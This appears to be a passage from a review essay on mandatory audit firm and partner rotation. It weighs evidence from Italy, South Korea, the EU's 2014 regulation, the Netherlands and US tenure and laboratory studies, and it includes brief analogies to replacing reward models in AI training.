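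The published version doesn't really contradict Cameran, Francis and colleagues. They compared a new auditor's early years with later ones, while Corbella and colleagues looked at what followed a change. Both studies also found that clients of large audit firms paid lower fees soon after a change. Whether the client gains overall depends on how many later years the researcher counts.

### Adding a limit for partners

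From 2006, Italy required companies to change their audit firm after nine years and their audit partner after six (later seven). Horton and colleagues used this to test whether changing the firm achieves anything that changing the partner doesn't. They studied 227 companies from 2006 to 2012, a total of 1,100 company-years. Of the 150 mandatory partner changes, 76 came with a change of firm and 74 did not.

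Their regression has this form, leaving out the company's size, debts and other characteristics:

quality measure = a × (new partner) + b × (new audit firm) + other factors

"New partner" is 1 in any year when the partner has to change, including when the firm changes. "New audit firm" is 1 only when the firm changes. The effect of replacing just the partner is therefore a, and the effect of replacing the firm is a + b. The study estimated these effects on three measures of audit quality: abnormal working capital accruals, a second estimate of unexplained accruals based on cash flows, and the part of customer debts that revenue growth doesn't explain. Each measure is the absolute size of the unexplained amount, so a lower figure means better auditing.

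These measures fell by 26% to 36% when a new partner took over. Replacing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Investors seemed to agree, since share returns followed reported profit more closely after a new partner arrived and less closely after a new firm did. That difference disappeared when Horton and colleagues looked only at the year of the change and the year before it. They also found that a new firm made little difference before 2006, when only firms had to rotate.

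Horton and colleagues do not treat this as settling the matter in favour of partner rotation. A new firm might benefit from its new partner's fresh view of the accounts, then lose that benefit because it doesn't know the client. But the partner changes might also have worked only because the firm would have to leave later. A partner who inherits a colleague's mistake has a reason to keep quiet, since exposing it would embarrass the firm, but keeping quiet is riskier if a competitor will read the files in three years. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so nobody can test this second explanation there. Horton and colleagues point out that research on the United States, which has only partner rotation, failed to find such gains.

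The partner limit applied immediately to partners who had already served six years or more, so 40 of the 150 partner changes fell in 2006. The regression controls for anything that affected all companies in a given year, but those 40 departing partners had little warning, so they couldn't have spent years preparing for a successor, as partners under an established rule could.

Under a nine-year limit for the firm and a seven-year limit for the partner, one partner might serve seven years and the next only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, expected the partner with the shorter stretch to put less effort into learning about the client. That partner benefits from the effort for fewer years, and the previous partner can't pass on everything that matters. The paper found lower audit quality at companies whose partner had the shorter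 horizon. Tempo describes an earlier draft, which also found lower fees for these partners.

This supports Lennox's point about short terms and incentives. It also suggests an easy improvement, which is to limit partners to five years. The nine years would then divide into five and four, and nobody would need to take over a client for just two. Keeping the seven-year limit but splitting the term evenly would also work.

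### South Korea's six-year rule

Nearly all the Italian results compare one part of an auditor's term with another, under a rule that applied throughout. Because the law, the market and often the company stay the same, these comparisons are good for studying how audits change as the auditor stays, but they can't show whether Italy would have better audits without the rule. Testing that requires evidence from a country that changed its rule, as South Korea did twice within a few years.

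*Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) describes how South Korea's rotation rule came about. Until 1982, the regulator assigned an auditor to every listed company. Companies then began choosing their own, which gave them more power over the auditor. From 1997, after the Asian financial crisis, companies had to keep an auditor for at least three years, and audit partners had to rotate after five. Regulators soon cut the partner limit to three years.

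South Korea's accounting scandals continued while partner rotation was in force. Daewoo, one of the country's largest conglomerates, collapsed in 1999 after years of false accounts. In 2003 it emerged that SK Global had overstated its earnings by 1.5 trillion won, and the financial regulator announced that about one domestic company in three was committing accounting fraud. Regulators concluded that partner rotation wasn't enough, and that year they adopted a rule requiring companies to change audit firms every six years. The rule took effect in 2006.

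South Korea's rotation rule lasted until 2010, when the country was adopting international accounting standards and businesses were complaining about the cost of double regulation. Choi and colleagues don't describe any finding that the rule had failed. Political pressure seems to have led to its repeal, much as it had led to its adoption.

Few of the auditor relationships that the rule ended were very long. Of the 334 companies in the sample that had to change auditors between 2006 and 2009, more than half had kept their auditor for eight years or less, and 78% for ten or less. Only about 7% had kept theirs for 20 years or more. If independence declines mainly after 15 or 20 years, an average over these companies would barely reflect the benefit of ending such long relationships.

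### Korean accruals, hours and fees

South Korean companies disclose audit hours as well as fees, which gave Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) data that researchers in most countries lack. In *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, they compared companies that had to change auditors with companies that had long-serving auditors before 2006, and with companies that changed voluntarily after the rule came in. Discretionary accruals at the companies that had to change did not differ significantly from those in either comparison group. This rules out a large effect in either direction but not a moderate one, because accrual models detect manipulation poorly.

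Companies that had to switch auditors paid significantly higher fees than companies had paid before the rule, but lower fees than those that stayed with their auditor after 2006. As in Italy, the new auditors were offering a discount. It shows up only when companies are compared within the same years, because the general rise in fees was larger than the discount.

Hours and fees also rose at companies that hadn't changed auditors. Kwon and colleagues think the rule affected the whole market. Low balling could be one reason, since a six-year limit should raise fees even at companies not yet due to change auditors. It explains the extra hours less well. Auditors may have worked harder because they knew a competitor would soon inspect the files.

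The rule may also have had little to do with the change. After so many scandals, regulators and investors were probably demanding more from auditors anyway. The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that it can't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed at about the same time. The companies that didn't rotate auditors are a useful check, but they aren't an untouched control group if the rule changed their audits too.

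### Comparing companies with their own past

Choi and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by looking more closely at timing. South Korean companies reached their limit in different years, so in a calendar year such as 2007, some had just changed auditors and others had not yet done so. They compared the 334 companies after their forced change with the same companies in the six years before it. They also compared them with 144 companies that had changed voluntarily and so avoided a forced change.

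They estimated unexplained accruals with the modified Jones model and a version that also allows for profitability, and looked at both the direction and the size of those accruals. Quality after a forced change was lower or no different, depending on the measure and the comparison. They reported no comparison that showed the improvement regulators had hoped for. Longer tenure was associated with better quality.

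Choi and colleagues go too far in treating even an unchanged result as evidence that the loss of knowledge does harm. If accruals stay the same, the new auditor's independence may have made up for their lack of knowledge, or the measure may have missed both effects. The rule would still have wasted money in that case, but it wouldn't have made audits worse.

Their data also over-represent a new auditor's first two years, when the Italian evidence suggests that audits are weakest. A company that changed auditor in 2006 contributes up to four years with its new auditor, but one that changed in 2009 contributes only one, and nearly two thirds of the companies changed in 2008 or 2009. If every company had complete records, about three quarters of the observations after a change would come from those first two years. South Korea repealed the rule in 2010, so few auditors there served a full six-year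 term under it, and we can't say whether they would have improved.

The comparison may also overstate the old auditors' usual quality, because it uses their last three years before a forced change. In those years they had no renewal to hope for and a competitor was about to take over. The Italian studies suggest that these could be an auditor's most careful years, so Choi and colleagues may be comparing the old auditor's best work with the new auditor's worst. Since mandatory rotation produces both, a fair assessment would average over whole terms.

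The type of successor firm made a clear difference. Abnormal accruals fell among the 85 of 334 companies that moved from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four. Another 145 moved from one Big Four firm to another, 71 moved from one smaller firm to another, and 33 moved from a Big Four firm to a smaller one. A quarter of the companies therefore ended up with a stronger auditor, but the law required only a change of auditor and left the choice of successor to them.

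Mali and Lim, in *Conservative Reporting and Incremental Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Policy*, repeated the exercise with a different measure, how quickly bad news reaches the accounts. After a forced change of audit firm, companies reported losses more slowly than they had in 2000 to 2005, when they only had to change audit partners, and more slowly than companies that changed firms voluntarily. Companies that had kept the same audit firm for more than eight years reported losses faster than the rest. Moving from a smaller firm to one of the Big Four more than offset the slowdown from rotation.

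These results agree with those of Choi and colleagues, but results from another country or period would add more confidence. Lim and Mali worked on both studies, and both cover the same few years in South Korea. Those years include the global financial crisis, when companies had unusual losses to report or delay. Mali and Lim also cite Kwon and colleagues as finding that rotation lowered audit quality, but Kwon and colleagues reported no significant change, so counting citations would overstate the evidence against the South Korean rule.

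### Letting the regulator choose

South Korea later introduced a different kind of rotation, in which the regulator periodically assigns the auditor. This goes further than the 2006 rule because the company no longer chooses the next auditor, so it can't pick one for a particular bias as companies do in Lu and Sivaramakrishnan's model.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta describe a 2009 study by Kim and Yi on assigned auditors, which predates the end of either rule. It examined companies that the South Korean regulator had singled out as likely to manipulate their accounts, and found that they manipulated their earnings less after the regulator imposed a new auditor. This finding concerns intervention at companies under suspicion, although Horton and colleagues list it as evidence about the mandatory rotation rule. Kim and Yi themselves warned against applying it to rotation in general. A company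 under suspicion has a strong reason to behave for a while, whoever its auditor is. A regulator that picks out companies with unusually bad figures will also often see better ones the next year, even if the new auditor does nothing.

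## The European Union's 2014 audit reform

Italy and South Korea each required rotation only in their own markets. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) extended it to every member state, with a basic limit of ten years. Researchers have since found that a new audit firm focuses on noticeably different parts of the accounts. They haven't shown that it gets those accounts right more often, partly because the EU introduced rotation alongside several other reforms.

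### Ten years, with exceptions

The Regulation covers "public-interest entities", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. It has applied since 17 June 2016.

A company may hire an auditor for as little as one year and then renew, but the total can't exceed ten years. Neither the audit firm nor any other member of its network within the Union may then audit the company for four years. The partner leading the audit has to leave after seven years and can't return for three. The firm also has to rotate its other senior staff gradually.

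Member states can set a shorter limit, as Italy does, or allow a longer one. If the company puts the audit out to public tender after ten years and the current auditor wins, it can stay for up to 20 years. If the company instead hires a second audit firm and the two sign a joint report, the limit is 24 years. Shareholders have to approve either extension, and the national regulator can grant two more years in exceptional cases. Years served by a firm that the auditor has taken over also count toward the limit, so a merger doesn't reset the auditor's tenure.

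So the "ten-year rule" can allow up to 24 years, depending on the country. The difference may affect how independent auditors seem to outsiders. Federsel, in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites a 2018 study by Quick and Schmidt in which rotation had no overall effect on perceived independence, but auditors seemed more independent under a ten-year limit than under a 24-year one.

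The Regulation also includes rules to reduce the loss of knowledge when a company changes auditor. The outgoing auditor must give its successor access to all relevant information about the company and its latest audit. That includes detailed reports from earlier years to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor. It also includes anything the outgoing auditor has reported to the authorities, such as suspected fraud. The outgoing auditor must be able to prove to the regulator that it gave its successor this access.

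Lawmakers staggered the deadlines according to how long the auditor had already served when the Regulation entered into force in June 2014, because ending every long relationship in 2016 would have been very disruptive. The last column below is a rough calculation for companies that don't get an extension.

| Auditor's tenure in June 2014 | Deadline | Longest possible total tenure |
|---|---|---|
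| 20 years or more | No new or renewed contract from 17 June 2020 | 26 years or more |
| 11 to 19 years | No new or renewed contract from 17 June 2023 | 20 to 28 years |
| 10 years or less | The ordinary limit, with some leeway for existing contracts | 10 to 12 years |

Under these rules, an auditor that had served 19 years by 2014 could stay three years longer than one that had served 20. An auditor with ten years had to leave by about 2016, while one with 11 could stay until 2023. These jumps make little sense as policy, but they are very useful for research because companies on either side of a cutoff should be much alike.

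### Why the Commission wanted firms to change too

European law already required audit partners to rotate before 2014, so the European Commission had to explain why that wasn't enough. It made its case in a 2011 impact assessment, which *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020) summarises. The Commission worried that familiarity and stale routines could weaken auditors' independence, and some supporters hoped that auditors would do better work if they expected a successor to review it.

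The Commission also argued that regular changes of audit firm could give smaller firms a chance to compete. In 2011 the Big Four had more than 85% of the market in the great majority of member states. Partner rotation couldn't help with that, since the audit firm keeps the client. The firm also keeps its fees, so a new partner has much the same financial reason to please the client as the old one had.

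Opponents, including many auditors and members of the European Parliament, replied that partner rotation was sufficient. They also pointed out that Italy's audit market was as concentrated as other countries' after decades of firm rotation. The Commission conceded that changing auditors brings extra costs in the first year or two. It therefore wanted contracts of at least five years with one renewal, but the final law allows an initial contract as short as one year.

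### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The ten-year limit is still in force. After the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard, the Commission held a consultation on company reporting and auditing in 2021 and studied how the reform was working. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, gave its conclusion in *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* (2025). She said the 2014 reform had brought real improvements and the Commission saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules.

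The Commission saw a case for changing how governments supervise auditors, because national regulators have very different powers and resources. Accountancy Europe's *EU audit supervision reform* (2025), the profession's reply, urged great care with any change. Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee* reports that a consultation followed in April 2026 and that a proposal may follow later in the year. The consultation covered supervision, not the length of an auditor's term. The Commission has until 17 June 2028 to report on how the Regulation as a whole has worked.

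Albuquerque cites feedback from stakeholders to support the claim that rotation and the limits on consulting improved audits. Federsel likewise mentions that the Commission's 2022 study recorded benefits that audit committee members perceived. These people know the subject well, but they can't easily tell what their audits would have been like without the reform. The Dutch evidence is useful because it includes both opinions and company records.

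### Companies that changed before they had to

Before the European rule, the Dutch parliament adopted its own eight-year rotation limit in 2012, to apply from January 2014. The government postponed it to 2016, then dropped it in 2015 in favour of the Regulation. By then many companies had already changed auditors to prepare for it. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies changed auditors at least once in the financial years 2012 to 2016, and five of them did so twice.

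They searched the companies' annual reports for seven signs of a strict or independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion, a late report or a change in accounting principles. They didn't estimate accruals. Six of the seven had no statistical relationship with rotation. The exception was a profit warning or an asset write-down, which an auditor may have pressed for. Their estimates imply that the probability of either was about 7% in the old auditor's last year, compared with 17% in an ordinary year.

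De Jong and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a departing auditor would have nothing left to gain from pleasing the client. They suggest that auditors may lose interest once they know they're leaving. The result is weak evidence, however, because with seven signs and three kinds of year to compare (the last year, the first year and the year of the decision), we'd expect about one result of this strength by chance alone. Profit warnings also depend on how the business is doing, which has little to do with the auditor.

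The paper is better known for its conclusion that errors are more likely in first-year audits, which is based on a survey rather than a count of errors. In the autumn of 2017, de Jong and colleagues questioned auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts. About 57% of respondents thought the risk of deficiencies was higher in a new auditor's first year, and 18% disagreed. Auditors of public-interest entities were less likely to agree than the other respondents. These auditors know the most about first-year audits, but they also have a reputation to defend.

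Stakeholders nevertheless supported the rule. These are their answers to some of the main questions, leaving out those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum term for auditors is desirable | 66% | 26% |
| The rules help to counter excessive familiarity | 70% | 19% |
| The rules strengthen independence | 61% | 24% |
| The rules increase audit quality | 39% | 35% |
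| The rules help smaller audit firms to gain access | 34% | 45% |
| Audit quality is higher in a new auditor's first year | 21% | 43% |

People who believed that rotation makes auditors more independent were thus much less sure that it makes audits better. These views are consistent under DeAngelo's definition, in which audit quality depends on the auditor's ability to find problems as well as on independence. One respondent estimated that an auditor needs three years to understand a company, then has four balanced years, followed by two affected by the coming departure. If that's right, fewer than half the years under a ten-year limit are good.

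Auditors sometimes publicly acknowledged the difficulty of a first-year audit. In at least 17 of the first-year audits (23%), the new auditor's report listed the first-year audit itself among the most important matters. In 14 of these, the main issue was getting to know the company and its controls.

Audit fees also came under pressure in the Netherlands, as they had in Italy, though mostly at prestigious clients. Among companies in the AEX index, the 25 largest on the Amsterdam exchange, fees fell by an average of 9.4% in the new auditor's first year. At other listed companies they rose by an average of 16.3%, but the median rise was only 0.9%, so a few very large increases must account for most of that average. De Jong and colleagues call the discount a "trophy client effect". One respondent claimed that first-year fees were often 50% below cost.

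A lower fee could mean that the audit firm accepts a loss, as the theory of low balling predicts. But at least one company told its shareholders that it had used the change of auditor to cut the audit to the legal minimum, by having fewer of its subsidiaries audited. In a study of fees, this drawback of rotation could easily look like a saving.

The result from Germany is more favourable. Federsel describes a 2023 study by Friedrich and colleagues of how German auditors behaved in anticipation of the new rule. The study found lower accruals in first-year audits of smaller public companies. Friedrich and colleagues argue that auditors worked carefully to build a reputation because many other companies would soon be looking for a new auditor. If so, the benefit came from the number of companies about to change auditors, and might shrink once they have done so.

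### What a new audit firm looks at

For decades an audit report contained little more than the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts passed. The 2014 reform added a section on the most significant risks of misstatement, known as key audit matters, and how the auditor responded to them. A typical one might be the value of a recently acquired subsidiary or the timing of revenue from long contracts. To choose them, the auditor starts with everything discussed with the company's board, narrows it to the matters that needed significant attention, and selects the most important of those.

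Key audit matters let researchers see what an auditor worried about, which accruals can't reveal. If a new auditor takes a fresh look, the key audit matters should change. Federsel tested this with 6,103 company-years of data from 2018 to 2022, covering 1,542 non-financial companies from 29 European countries. The companies changed audit firms 555 times and changed only the partner 1,089 times.

The average report had about two and a half key audit matters. The table gives simple averages, before any adjustment for differences between companies.

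| | No change | New partner only | New audit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters in the report | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Matters that are new this year | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Matters dropped since last year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Share of matters that are new | 19% | 22% | 37% |

Federsel found that a new audit firm raised the share of new matters by 18.2 percentage points and a new partner by 2.9, after adjusting for company size, fees, losses, industry, country, year and other factors.

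Federsel offers several reasons why changing the partner makes so little difference. Senior staff rotate gradually, so most of the team stays when the partner leaves. The new partner can read all the firm's files, may have shadowed the old partner, and follows the same internal guidelines. A new audit firm, by contrast, replaces the whole team and its methods at once.

Studies elsewhere mostly agree. Federsel reports that studies in South Africa and China also found that new firms, but not new partners, brought new matters. A Norwegian study found that changing firms didn't affect the number of matters, while changing partners reduced it. This doesn't conflict much with Federsel's results, in which a new firm hardly changed the number either.

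Federsel's finding and the Italian results of Horton and colleagues could both be correct, although they look inconsistent. Horton and colleagues found that a new partner improved the accounts and a new firm added nothing, but they measured unexplained accruals, while Federsel measured changes of topic. A new partner might examine the same risks more strictly, and a new firm might examine different risks without examining them any better.

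Compared with an ordinary year, a new audit firm adds about half a matter more per report and drops about half a matter more, so the total stays about the same. The new firm may have spotted a risk that its predecessor missed and set aside one that is no longer important, or it may have failed to recognise a risk that its predecessor understood. A fresh look and a loss of knowledge, the two effects at the centre of the debate, would produce the same figures. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether the dropped matters and the added ones later led to restatements.

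The same ambiguity would arise if developers replaced a reward model and the new one ranked many answers differently. The disagreement would show that the two models make different errors, but developers would still need human labels, or some other standard, to find out which model was right.

The fresh-look result needs care for two further reasons. The first is the Dutch habit of listing a first-year audit as a key matter in itself. If auditors across Europe did that in 23% of first-year audits, and the database counted those entries like any others, they would make up 0.23 of the extra 0.5 new matters, so nearly half of the apparent fresh look would only record that the auditor was new.

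The other comes from a British study by Rousseau and Zehms, which Federsel also cites. They found that the matters an auditor reports for a new client tend to resemble those the auditor reports for existing clients. Some of the novelty may therefore reflect the auditor's habits rather than anything new the auditor saw in the company. The resemblance was stronger for the same partner than for the same firm, which suggests that individual partners have more influence than Federsel's small effect implies.

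Federsel found that the fresh look lasted only for the year of the change, and that reports contained fewer new matters the longer an auditor had served. Stability isn't necessarily bad, since a company's biggest risks may be the same every year. But if rotation is meant to stop managers from predicting what the auditor will check, one unpredictable year in ten is a modest gain.

### Passing on the files without passing on the mistakes

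The handover duty makes changing auditors easier, but it might also make the new auditor's review less fresh. In the simple model of how often to change evaluators, a better handover lowers the cost of each change, while inherited errors reduce the benefit. For example, the same file can explain how the company's pension scheme works, which saves the new auditor weeks, and why the predecessor considered the scheme low-risk, which may persuade the new auditor not to check it.

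When de Jong and colleagues asked how to improve the transition, respondents mentioned the handover file most often, and most of them wanted a fuller one. One objected that an extensively regulated handover conflicts with the idea of a fresh perspective. The Regulation doesn't specify the file's contents in much detail, so practice probably varies, and researchers studying the reform haven't yet compared brief handovers with detailed ones.

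As a compromise, the new auditor could receive the facts about the company immediately but read the predecessor's risk assessments only after making its own, and then investigate each disagreement. Developers could similarly train a new reward model on the old preference labels but not the old model's scores, though any mistakes in the labels would still carry over.

### Rotation was only part of the reform

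If audits improved across Europe after 2016, rotation would be only one possible reason, because the same law changed several other things for the same companies.

- Auditors can no longer sell their audit clients many kinds of tax advice, bookkeeping, legal work and other services. For most of the services that remain legal, fees can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.
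- Audit reports have to describe the main risks, which exposes the auditor's work to more scrutiny.
- Audit committees run the selection of a new auditor, receive a more detailed private report and have to approve permitted consulting work.
- National regulators gained stronger powers to inspect and punish auditors.

The consulting limits alone could have had a large effect. According to Albuquerque, these audit firms earn an average of 67% of their revenue from services other than audits. A firm that hopes to sell expensive advice to a client has a reason to audit it leniently, even if the firm was only recently appointed.

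Consistent with this concern, Mnif and Bouassida (2026) found that discretionary accruals were lower after the reform, but audit quality was better where the auditor had served longer. If long service improves audits, rotation is unlikely to have caused the overall improvement, and the reform's other measures are better candidates. Rotation could still have helped, even if each change of auditor did harm, if auditors became more careful throughout their terms because they knew a rival would eventually read their files. A comparison of audits before and after the reform can't distinguish between these explanations.

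Federsel's comparison mostly avoids the problem, since all the companies were already subject to the reform and the regression compares them within the same years. However, in 454 of the 555 changes of audit firm, the company switched before the law required it. Some may have done so because of a dispute or to find a more agreeable auditor. The effect was about the same for the 101 changes at the legal limit, which raised the share of new matters by 19.2 points. This suggests that the choice of timing doesn't explain the change of topics, but it doesn't rule out an influence on other outcomes.

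### What the staggered deadlines could reveal

The transitional rules allow a better test of audit quality by comparing two groups of companies. Those whose auditor had served 20 to 22 years in June 2014 had to change from 2020, while those whose auditor had served 17 to 19 years could wait until 2023. Both groups got the new reports and the stronger audit committees at the same time, so between 2020 and 2023 they differed mainly in whether the law had forced them to find a new auditor.

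Here is how the calculation would work, with invented figures for the average size of discretionary accruals as a share of assets.

| Group | 2017–2019 | 2021–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in 2020 | 5.0% | 4.2% | −0.8 points |
| Deadline in 2023 | 5.0% | 4.5% | −0.5 points |

Accruals fell by 0.8 points in the first group and by 0.5 points in the group that didn't yet have to rotate. Assuming that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the earlier deadline accounts for only the 0.3-point difference. A simple before-and-after comparison of the first group would have attributed all 0.8 points to rotation.

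Some companies in the second group will have changed auditors early, and some in the first will have kept theirs through a tender or joint audit. Researchers should still sort companies by legal deadline rather than by whether they changed auditors, because companies didn't choose their deadlines. Researchers can then adjust for the companies whose timing didn't match their group. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second had changed auditors by 2021, the estimated effect of a change is the 0.3-point gap between the groups divided by (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.6 points.

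The comparison would still have two weaknesses. It covers only a new auditor's first two years or so, when the Italian evidence suggests that audits are worst. The second group's auditors were also nearing their own departure, and if they became stricter, as Italian auditors did, the benefit of rotation would look too small. Following both groups beyond 2023 would help with the first weakness, because the early group's new auditors would by then have several years of experience.

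The consulting limits cause a subtler difficulty. The 70% cap applies only after an auditor has sold permitted services to the client for three years in a row, so changing auditors loosens this safeguard for a few years. The Netherlands would avoid this problem, since Dutch law banned auditors from selling any other services to these clients in 2013. It also allows no extension beyond ten years. But so many Dutch companies changed auditors early that few would be left to compare.

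Where the law allows a tender after ten years, a company can reopen the contract and keep its auditor, while a company in the Netherlands has to change auditors. Comparing similar companies under the two systems could show whether competition for the contract achieves as much as removing the incumbent, without losing the auditor's knowledge of the company.

As with the Italian data, researchers can't use staggered deadlines to measure how a limit affects auditors who are far from reaching it, because every company in the comparison has a limit. They would need companies outside the rule, such as unlisted ones, but these differ from listed companies in many other ways.

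## Tenure studies, partner rotation and laboratory experiments with auditors

The United States has never required listed companies to change audit firms, so researchers there can study auditors who have kept the same client for decades, which is impossible in Italy. Most have compared companies with long-serving auditors to companies with new ones, and the long-serving auditors usually perform better. But companies choose how long to keep an auditor, and that choice could produce the same result even if tenure had no effect. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who rotates. Studies of partner rotation reduce it where a law sets the rotation date.

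### Research on a rule that never came

In 1999 Lynn Turner, then chief accountant of the US securities regulator, asked academics whether long auditor-client relationships lead to more audit failures and whether new auditors find what their predecessors missed. Florio recounts that in 2003 the GAO, which investigates for Congress, concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits, given the costs of changing firms and the knowledge lost. The GAO advised waiting to see how the 2002 reforms worked. The audit regulator tried to require rotation in 2011 but did not succeed.

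The prospect of a rule prompted a lot of research in the United States, the subject of 26 of the 80 studies in Florio's review that deal only with firm rotation. Researchers had no mandatory rotations to examine there, so most used tenure as a substitute, reasoning that if audits get better the longer an auditor stays, forcing a change should make them worse. Florio reports that American studies based on company records associated longer tenure with better audits, whichever proxy they used, and with less fraud in the accounts.

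The regulator later required auditors to disclose their tenure. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that companies' accounts then became more cautious and audits improved. The effect wasn't clearly larger for long-serving auditors, so auditors may have been responding to public attention in general.

### Why long relationships look good

Companies with weak accounts may change auditors more often because they disagree with their auditors, according to *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey write in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that auditors tend to drop their more aggressive clients, and that aggressive companies shop around for an auditor who will approve their accounts.

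Here is an invented example in which tenure does nothing. A hundred careful companies have unexplained accruals of 2% of assets and change auditors every 15 years. A hundred troubled companies have unexplained accruals of 6% and change every three years. These figures never vary, whoever the auditor is and however long the auditor has served. If the changes are spread evenly over time, a researcher who looks at all 200 companies in one year will see this:

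| Auditor's tenure | Careful companies | Troubled companies | Average unexplained accruals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | 20 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 4 to 15 years | 80 | 0 | 2.0% |

If a law made all 200 companies change auditors every three years, their overall average for unexplained accruals would stay at exactly 4%, even though long tenure appears to cut these accruals by more than half.

The remedy is to follow each company and its auditor over time and compare the pair only with itself. In the example, every pair would show a flat line. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, did this with real data. They found that long relationships already differed from short ones at the start, before tenure could have had any effect. After giving each relationship its own baseline, they found no evidence that audit quality changed with tenure.

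This undermines much of the American evidence against rotation, but it doesn't support rotation either. If audits neither improve nor worsen with tenure, a forced change adds the cost of a handover with no obvious benefit. However, comparisons within a single relationship between auditor and client can't show what a successor would have found, because they end when the relationship does.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, address that question more directly. They compared companies that all had misstatements in their accounts and found that discovery took longer where the audit firm had served longer. This could be true even if Zhou and colleagues are right, because an auditor can do equally good work every year and still miss the same error each time. The weakness of the measure is that it covers only misstatements that somebody eventually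 discovered.

Some American researchers have studied the auditor changes forced by the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. This removes most of the clients' choice about whether to switch. But the new auditors were taking over accounts that a discredited firm had approved, during a national scandal, and probably checked them much harder than they would after a routine rotation.

In *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, Cheynel and Zhou (2024; a different Zhou) built a mathematical model of companies and audit firms that plan ahead, fitted it to data, and simulated a rotation rule. In the fitted model, longer tenure makes audits better and less costly to produce, so clients misstate less. Cheynel and Zhou conclude that rotation would lose these benefits by ending long relationships. The companies never experienced such a rule, so the simulation is a forecast. It is only as good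 as the model's separation of the effects of tenure from differences between companies that keep their auditors and those that don't, and the result of Zhou and colleagues is a reason to doubt that these are easy to separate.

Developers would face the same problem if they compared reward models by how long they had been in use. They tend to keep a reward model while training goes well and replace it when something looks wrong, so those used longest would look better even if length of use made no difference.

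### Rotation in the laboratory

An experimenter can assign rotation at random, so troubled companies can't sort themselves into one group. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) compared four regimes: no rule, a retention rule, a rotation rule, and both rules together. The retention rule requires a company to keep its auditor for a set term, and the rotation rule requires the auditor to leave at the end of a set term.

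The design separates two sources of pressure on an auditor. Retention stops the manager from dismissing an auditor who gives an unwelcome opinion, while rotation removes the future fees that an auditor would lose if dismissed. In the two regimes with rotation, the participants playing auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour. This result fits DeAngelo's account of fees better than Summer's model, in which an auditor with no future profits at stake has no reason to be honest.

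Bowlin and colleagues tested the other common argument for rotation, that auditors become too trusting. Their 2015 experiment paired participants anonymously over a computer network. In each pair, one played a manager, who chose conservative or aggressive reporting and could make nonbinding claims about that choice. The other played an auditor, who decided whether to believe the claims and whether to do a cheap or an expensive audit.

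For the auditor, a cheap audit was the best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if not. For the manager, aggressive reporting was the best choice against a cheap audit and the worst against an expensive one. These invented payoffs have the same order:

| | Conservative report | Aggressive report |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap audit | Auditor 10, manager 6 | Auditor 0, manager 10 |
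| Expensive audit | Auditor 6, manager 6 | Auditor 6, manager 0 |

No pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always does cheap audits, the manager reports aggressively. The auditor then switches to expensive audits, the manager becomes conservative, and the auditor is tempted to save money again. So the auditor has to guess how the manager will report. With these payoffs, a cheap audit earns 10 multiplied by the probability that the report is conservative, and an expensive one always earns 6, so the auditor should choose the cheap audit only if that probability is above 60%. A little extra trust could therefore do a lot of damage, because an auditor whose confidence that the report is conservative rises from 55% to 65% goes from checking carefully to hardly checking.

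The experiment varied whether the auditors rotated and whether they concentrated on how likely the manager's claim was to be true or how likely it was to be false.

| Auditor's question | Long relationship | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the claim to be true? | Too trusting | More sceptical |
| How likely is the claim to be false? | More sceptical | Too trusting |

Bowlin and colleagues attribute the reversal to confidence. People who have dealt with the same person for some time feel able to judge that person, and they find plenty of reasons to believe or doubt them, whichever they are looking for. A newcomer has less material for either. Rotation therefore helps auditors who look for reasons to believe and harms those who look for fraud.

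This clever result is awkward for both sides of the debate, since both usually assume that familiarity makes people trusting. I would put more weight on its direction than on its size.

Accounting Today's *Study Questions Impact of Audit Firm Rotation on Auditor Skepticism* reports that the participants were students who didn't know they were playing auditors. The neutral labels kept them from acting out what they thought an auditor should do, but their relationships lasted for one experiment rather than 20 years. They also had no company to learn about, so the experiment left out the main drawback of rotation.

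Bowlin and colleagues suggest that getting auditors to think about how a claim might be false could be a cheaper remedy than rotation. The equivalent for a language-model judge would be to keep the judge and change its prompt, but an experiment on students is not evidence that this would work.

### Changing the partner and keeping the files

Partner rotation is a fairly good test of what a new partner can do when little knowledge is lost, because the audit firm keeps its files. The best results come from China and the United States, and they conflict.

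China requires the partners who sign an audit to rotate after five years, or after two for a newly listed company. Since 2006, audit firms there have also had to tell the Ministry of Finance each public company's pre-audit profit. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* explains that if the audited profit differs from the earlier figure, the auditor found a misstatement and had it corrected. Such corrections are very close to DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, much closer than accruals are.

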